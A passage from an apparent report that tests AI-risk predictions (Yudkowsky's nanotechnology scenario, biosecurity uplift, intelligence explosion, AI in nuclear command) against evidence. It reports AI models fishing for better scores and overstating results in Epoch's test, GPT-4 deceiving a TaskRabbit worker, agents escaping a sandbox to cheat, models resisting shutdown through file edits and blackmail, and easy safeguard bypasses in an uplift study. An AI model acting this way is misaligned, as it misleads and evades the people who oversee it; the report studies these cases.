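or about 1 in 65,000. With twenty designs per part, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.891²⁰, or 90%, for each part and 59% for all five. But somebody now has to test a hundred proteins to find out which ones work. If every order takes 72 hours, a week has room for two rounds, however fast the AI thinks.

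Yudkowsky's side has since conceded some of this. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI would have to spend time on physical experiments. The two sides now disagree about how many experiments it would need.

### The order and the helper

Laboratories were already selling DNA by mail, so Yudkowsky did not have to predict the second step. His scenario leaves out screening, in which a supplier compares an order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Stewart, in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, calls stronger screening vital and notes that scientists have been able to make viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also finds gaps in screening and in US rules on risky research.

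AI has recruited human helpers too. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with some help from the testers, got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, where people restocked the shelves at its request. Both jobs were trivial, but the Arup fraud suggests that a convincing forgery can get an employee to do something much more serious.

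AI hardly needs to trick anyone in laboratories where it already runs the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments and carry them out. People built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner worries that such laboratories lower the skill a user needs, but the published work does not measure by how much.

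### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Nobody has achieved the fourth or fifth step. Scientists were already arguing over whether the end point was possible. In 1986 Drexler proposed "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought they could not work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their exchange of letters.

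Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction. These fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells, bring reactive molecules together without fingers.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and asked where the water would come from. Known enzymes work in water, and living things cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use tiny conveyors and positioning devices to press molecules together in the right orientation. He said this would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley countered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that without something very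 like an enzyme, few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler made the better argument about fingers. Smalley's other objection, about water, is stronger, though it does not prove that assemblers are impossible. It is a particular problem for Yudkowsky's scenario, which starts with proteins in liquid. Drexler himself expected a long engineering effort in stages. Machines built in solution would give chemists limited control over reactions, which would help them build better machines. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the last two steps complete this work in days. Protein design has advanced the first stage, but nobody has used protein machines to build dry, general-purpose ones.

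Few people are trying to develop atomically precise manufacturing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found that it received little explicit attention in universities, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. Physicists can move single atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope, but this is far short of building a machine that copies itself. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical review written with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, examines a later version of Yudkowsky's scenario in which the machines are diamond-like bacteria that run on sunlight.

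The forecasts were too optimistic about timing. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", a period that ended in 2020. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be reducing poverty and cleaning up the environment by the 2020s. Drexler could fairly reply that hardly anyone funded the work, so the absence of assemblers is weak evidence that physics forbids them.

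### Three good links out of five

Every step of the scenario has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Progress on protein folding, mail-order DNA and hired helpers therefore doesn't put the scenario 60% of the way to coming true. Yudkowsky (2006) applied the same arithmetic to evolution in a draft of the chapter. If an adaptation needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only 1 organism in 1,024 has all ten.

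The next table applies this to an AI trying to carry out his own scenario. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Design the proteins | 90% | 90% |
| Have them made | 90% | 81% |
| Find someone to mix them | 90% | 73% |
| Form a machine that takes instructions | 5% | 3.6% |
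| Build up to self-replicating machines | 10% | 0.36% |

Three of the five steps are nearly certain to succeed, but the whole plan has only about a 0.37% chance of working. Raising those three steps to 100% would increase that chance to only 0.5%.

This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, since anyone can make an event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". An AI that had managed the fourth step would have shown extraordinary skill, so a 10% chance of completing the fifth may be too low. Raising it to 50% increases the overall probability to 1.8%.

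He would also object that the AI can try other routes. Ten independent plans as good as this one would give it a 3.6% chance that at least one works, but the plans are not independent if they all rely on the same untested nanotechnology. Ten different ways to order and mix the proteins would still have at most a 0.5% chance of success between them. That limit would not apply to a route that avoids nanotechnology altogether, and biology might offer one, since living things already copy themselves.

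Defenders use the same arithmetic, since a barrier that stops half of all attempts at any one step halves the number that succeed overall. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that "severe harm requires a chain of successful steps" and describes safeguards placed along that chain.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Joy's worry is about whether AI can replace the training a would-be attacker lacks. Two studies with data from around 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

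*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a person using them. The sample was small, and participants knew whether they had AI.

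*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners. They worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the rest had only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, though this could be chance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

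One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it. In one task, 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures seemed to come from carrying out the procedure.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Of the 77 people, 60 ordered materials, 33 used the right ones, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step was therefore up to 41%. At that rate, about 25 people would have succeeded if all 60 had received and followed good advice, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spot bad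 advice may also be better at lab work. But the models did give bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but poor evidence about today's. In mid-2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model beat every earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never a reliable security strategy. However, these warnings are not independent, because SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, published all three and its staff also worked on the computer study. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Repeating the laboratory trial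 with current models would do more to settle the disagreement than another written test.

The known cases of worrying use involve scientists rather than beginners. Gounder describes five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research with possible weapons applications. Anthropic blocked them. Trained people already have the skills that the trials measure, so even a firm finding that AI does little for novices would not apply to them.

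### Verdicts

The nanotechnological weapon is rated "not seen". Mass destruction by a small group with AI's help is also rated "not seen", because nobody has publicly documented such an attack. AI giving untrained people expert-level answers about biology has been seen only in tests on a computer. The large laboratory trial found no significant difference between people with and without AI in how many completed the core tasks.

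There is no harm to trace, so the predicted route can be compared only with the steps that have occurred, and those happened differently. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to solve protein folding and go on to the later steps within days. Instead, researchers built a specialized program for folding, and six years later general-purpose models still rely on other programs and human laboratories to turn a design into a working protein. Joy's account has held up better because it involves people who want to do harm and need only knowledge from the machine. He was wrong about assemblers, but his warning about biology does not depend on them.

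## A small project that improves itself past everyone else

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario begins with an AI that has just made itself far more intelligent than people. Good had argued for such an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, he reasoned, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they could. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

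In the 1993 essay that dismissed confinement, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he feared "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". If one project built such a machine first, everyone's future would depend on that machine's goals, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct a mistake.

The full argument contains four claims that can come true separately:

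- AI will speed up AI research.
- The speed-up will feed on itself, so that progress keeps accelerating.
- The decisive part will take days or weeks.
- One small team will end up ahead of the world.

Good's reasoning covers only the speed-up and the feedback. Yudkowsky did most to defend the other two.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool, which would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results mostly to itself until it could undercut almost every industry on Earth. He wrote that tools do improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He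 counted at most three in history that had greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

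Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count because a mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain. By contrast, he argued, an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. He expected the resulting jump to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, or when firms share standards or need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. The two therefore disagreed mainly about which conditions would matter most in AI.

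### What the exponent decides

A simple equation separates the feedback from the speed. Let C be the capability of the best AI, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then

dC/dt = aCᵏ

where a sets the initial pace and k measures how much a more capable AI helps with the next improvement. If k is exactly 1, the solution is C = C₀eᵃᵗ, which is ordinary exponential growth from a starting capability C₀. For any other k it is

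C^(1−k) = C₀^(1−k) + (1 − k)at

Each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If k is below 1, growth continues but the doublings get longer, because the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the AI's ability to find them. If k is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and C reaches infinity at the finite time C₀^(1−k) / ((k − 1)a). The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

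| k | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 2 years |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a k above 1 means only that growth keeps speeding up until something else, such as chips or electricity, runs short. The growth also starts gradually. With k at 2, the seventh doubling is the first to take less than a week, and it begins after more than 23 months of visible acceleration. Yudkowsky's scenario of weeks or hours requires a more abrupt change. This could happen if people did the essential part of the research until an AI could suddenly do all of it. The equation would then apply only from that day, with a much larger a.

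The exponent also determines whether a small lead grows. Suppose a second project follows the same path three months behind. With k at 1, the leader stays 19% ahead. With k at 2, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower after a year, twice as capable after 21 months, and five times as capable about two months after that. The claim that one team will pull far ahead of everyone else therefore depends heavily on how strong the feedback is, unless the follower can copy the leader's work.

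### Anthropic at twice the pace

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

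Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and research questions often don't have clear answers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had, "based on what we expect from future models" and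 its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. This forecast comes from people with unusually good data, but it adds little to METR's measurement of what has already happened.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration

In the growth model, capability C grows at a fractional rate of aC^(k−1) per unit of time. That rate can double because C has risen and k is above 1, or because a one-time change raised the coefficient a. If capability had risen tenfold while the growth rate doubled, and nothing else had changed, k would be about 1.3. But other things did change, and nobody knows the right unit for capability.

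The blogger nostalgebraist argues for a single jump in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of models trained to reason, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores did so in late 2025 and have since followed a roughly straight line, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but probably don't explain most of the acceleration that continues today.

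Computing power is another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is computing power for experiments. For progress to triple with R unchanged, labour has to grow 7.4-fold. If R doubles, 4.2-fold is enough. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

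Cotra reaches a more dramatic conclusion from similar assumptions. If software improvements have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress, and labour accounts for half of what produces them, then effective labour must have grown four to nine times. The increase may now be about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. Cotra's estimate assumes METR is right about how much AI contributed, so it isn't independent evidence of that contribution.

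Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the most convincing reading. Progress has sped up considerably without a matching rise in computing power, so extra labour clearly has some use even when computers are scarce. The shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson thinks the evidence favours further acceleration but that it "could go either way", so k in the growth model could be above or below 1.

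### The method that the models could not rediscover

A test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), points in the other direction. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for the later stages of training a model and asked each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The group compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

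Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, which Fable 5 described in its working as fishing for better results. Both also wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more effective than they were. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper, still did not fully match the human method, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

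Epoch's results are compatible with METR's estimate because Epoch tested whether an AI can replace a researcher for a whole project, while METR measured what people and AI produce together. A laboratory can get twice as much done with assistants who write the code and run the experiments, even if it can't trust them to judge the results. Epoch's test was also small, with one method and a few attempts. But Good's argument depends on a machine that can do the whole job, and Epoch's results are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not.

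### Seven times faster at OpenAI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, measures models without using benchmark questions. A base model, before any further training, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it has not seen. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each word fragment that came next, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these scores, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

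Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear when log-perplexity is between 0.70 and 0.68. From 0.76, reaching that range takes about five to six months at the new rate and would have taken around three years at the old one.

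So progress has sped up at a second company, on a measure that is hard to improve by tuning a model for tests. The scores don't show why, because bigger training runs, better ideas from people and help from AI would all lower them. AI agents are doing more of the work. OpenAI reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they finish unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026). But Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which implies that the main effect has yet to arrive.

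### The price of a small project

Hanson's UberTool planned to spend millions, whereas Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments by November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Its deals with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom provide for up to ten gigawatts of computing capacity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

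The prediction could still be right about the number of people, since AI may soon let a few hundred researchers do the work of many thousands. But they would still need the reactors, which take years to build, involve suppliers and governments, and can't be built in secret.

No project has left the others behind, either. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after 2024 and Anthropic has since overtaken it. Several of Hanson's conditions help explain this. Anthropic rents computers from Google, which sells competing models, and competitors learn from published methods like the one in Epoch's test. Anthropic's redactions suggest that such leaks are valuable enough to stop. If the leaks stop while feedback gets stronger, Hanson's own list implies that leads will grow.

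### Who was right in 2008

Yudkowsky was more accurate about whether AI would be an unusual kind of tool. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be more plausible than UberTool. The evidence from Anthropic is a partial answer, since its tools seem to help build their successors to a degree that Engelbart's never did.

Hanson's predictions about who would benefit and how fast were more accurate. Many organizations have made progress over years, with large investments, and different ones have led at different times. He never denied that machine intelligence could greatly speed up growth, but he expected it to do so across the world economy rather than for a single team.

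Hanson and Yudkowsky were each half right about where intelligence would come from. Hanson emphasized accumulated knowledge and praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts by hand. Knowledge turned out to matter enormously, but models absorbed it from text. Yudkowsky expected one general design to beat a collection of special tricks. Pachocki describes modern AI in much that way, as mostly harnessing what a single simple training process produces. But Yudkowsky also scorned the hope that people could build a mind from neural networks without understanding how it worked, which is roughly what companies have done. Hanson thought computer copies of human brains would probably come first, but nobody is close to making one.

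### Verdicts

This report classes AI speeding up AI research as "has happened", based on METR's estimate, though the size of the effect is uncertain. AI is helping to design better AI, as Good described, but he expected a machine that already surpassed people at everything, and the present speed-up comes from models that still fail at whole research projects. Companies also directed the speed-up by setting out to automate their own research.

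A speed-up that keeps feeding on itself counts as "not seen". The pace has doubled once, which could be the start of such a process or the result of a single improvement in training. Two or three more years of measurements should show which, or less if k is well above 1.

A decisive leap in days or weeks has not been seen either. Anthropic's acceleration amounts to about two years of progress in one year. This does not rule out a sudden leap once AI can do the research alone.

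A small team overtaking the rest of the world is also "not seen", and this claim has held up worst. A single very large company could still do it, but its rivals and suppliers would probably notice in advance.

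## Computers in command of weapons

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has to build its own weapons, but in the films most people associate with dangerous AI, the trouble starts after a government gives a machine control of nuclear missiles.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US president hands command of the country's missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain. He reasons that a machine cannot panic, and that no enemy will attack if retaliation is certain. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and links with it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until people restore it.

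In *WarGames* (1983), the Air Force replaces its missile crews with a computer after many crews refuse to turn their launch keys in a drill. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. Officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, see the simulated missiles on their screens and prepare to retaliate. The computer later tries to launch real missiles to finish the game.

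In the *Terminator* films, the military network Skynet attacks in self-defence. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes the second film's explanation, which begins, "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after going online. When its operators try to switch it off, it attacks Russia so that Russia will strike back at the United States.

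Colossus and Skynet can do harm only because people gave them the power to launch nuclear weapons. In *WarGames*, human officers nearly start a war because a computer shows them a false attack. A rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would have stopped Colossus and Skynet, but it would not have prevented the false alarm.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of that rule. Israel and North Korea are missing from the table, which draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

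| State | Commitment | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times, whatever AI it uses | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 |
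| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role | Report to a treaty conference, 2026 |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement with the US, November 2024 |
| India | Decisions remain under human control | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use | Submission to the UN |

A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target until a person selects and authorizes the target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve anything. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on how to define the terms of their promises about human control, and are not discussing how to enforce them.

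Nuclear-armed states have also resisted other countries' efforts to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. In November 2025 a UN committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly adopted it that December, and every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

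The newest promise is broader and vaguer. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Under that wording, a person who glances at a list of targets and clicks "approve" counts as involved.

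The Soviet Union's Perimeter system of the 1980s, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest any country is known to have come to building Colossus. The leadership could activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a bunker. According to the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers.

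Such a system still has its attraction. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. The president in *Colossus* makes a similar argument.

Militaries gave computers some control of smaller weapons long ago. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. According to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), talks in Geneva on rules for autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, but Russian opposition had weakened the agreement.

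### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces already use language models, though no one has disclosed using them to launch weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude for classified work before deciding to move all of that work to other suppliers by October 2026, and that it has begun to deploy models tuned for military use.

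The move followed a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were "not reliable enough" for such weapons (Fortune, February 2026). He refused the Pentagon's final terms on February 26.

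The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. A month later, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, 17 former officials asked that court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

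The dispute is weak evidence that anyone plans to hand command of weapons to computers. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits, which is different from wanting a chatbot to fire missiles. But the dispute does show that a company's limits do little to restrain a customer who can buy from another supplier.

Militaries are more likely to let software prepare more and more of what people decide on than to formally give it the final decision. Israel's Lavender system, which is not a language model, rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts check each target independently. The analysts' formal role matters less than whether they have the time and information to disagree with the rating.

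### Simulated missiles on real screens

On November 9, 1979, a training program simulating a Soviet attack ran on NORAD's live warning computers. Screens at four command centres showed a massive missile strike. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. The film *WarGames* came out more than three years later, so it did not predict this incident.

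In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused American screens to show random numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

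Petrov's scepticism has a mathematical basis. Suppose that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on a given day, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. These figures are invented. The probability that an alarm is real is then

0.000001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If a second, independent system with the same error rates also reports an attack, the probability of a real attack rises to about 50%. But the four command centres in 1979 were not independent, because their screens all got the false data from the same source. Staffs that consult the same language model would not be independent either.

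Nobody has reported a language model causing a false alarm of this kind. Researchers have tested what models recommend in a crisis, and those recommendations would matter as much after a false warning as after a real one.

### Models in a nuclear crisis

The first widely discussed tests date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, which simulated a US-China crisis without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

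Payne ran a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself.

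| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column represents two games, and all-out war was an accident in both. Random accidents in the game could replace a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a wide tactical campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its single case, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

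The results in the tactical column are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons or escalated further in 17% of its open-ended games, compared with all of its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

Jensen and colleagues asked single questions instead of running games. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers, and 75 scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. With variations and five runs of each prompt, this produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both nuclear use (1.9%) and no escalation (58%).

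The two studies' rates differ partly because one is per choice and the other is per game. A model that chooses nuclear use 1.9% of the time has a 26% chance (1 − 0.981¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16 turns, the average length of Payne's games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found, so the game itself must have raised the rates. Payne's models were competing for a score against an opponent that was also escalating.

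There are good reasons not to read either study as a forecast. No government has proposed letting a model act as head of state. The researchers wrote the options, and a model told that it leads a declining power in a contest with a winner may treat the scenario as a game to win. The answers also vary between runs, and the rates depend on the questions as well as the model. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, five runs of the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt also mentioned a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

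The instability is a serious problem in itself, though, because someone who asks a model for advice in a crisis will probably ask only once, and would not know that the model might have recommended something else on a second attempt.

### "Skynet Day"

"Skynet Day" refers to July 22, 2026, when news was spreading that OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face. Kellman and Bahr trace the name, which comes from the *Terminator* films, to the shock of an AI acting in ways its makers did not anticipate.

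The comparison fits the surprise but little else. The agents had no weapons, and nobody had given them command of anything. They were trying to cheat on a test, while Skynet attacks because people try to switch it off.

No AI system is publicly known to have used a weapon to avoid being switched off. The best-known report of one, from 2023, is false. Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that killed its operator for interfering with its mission, then explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The models that resisted shutdown in laboratory tests did so by editing files or using blackmail. Those tests are a reason to keep such models away from weapons, but they don't show what a model in a weapons system would do.

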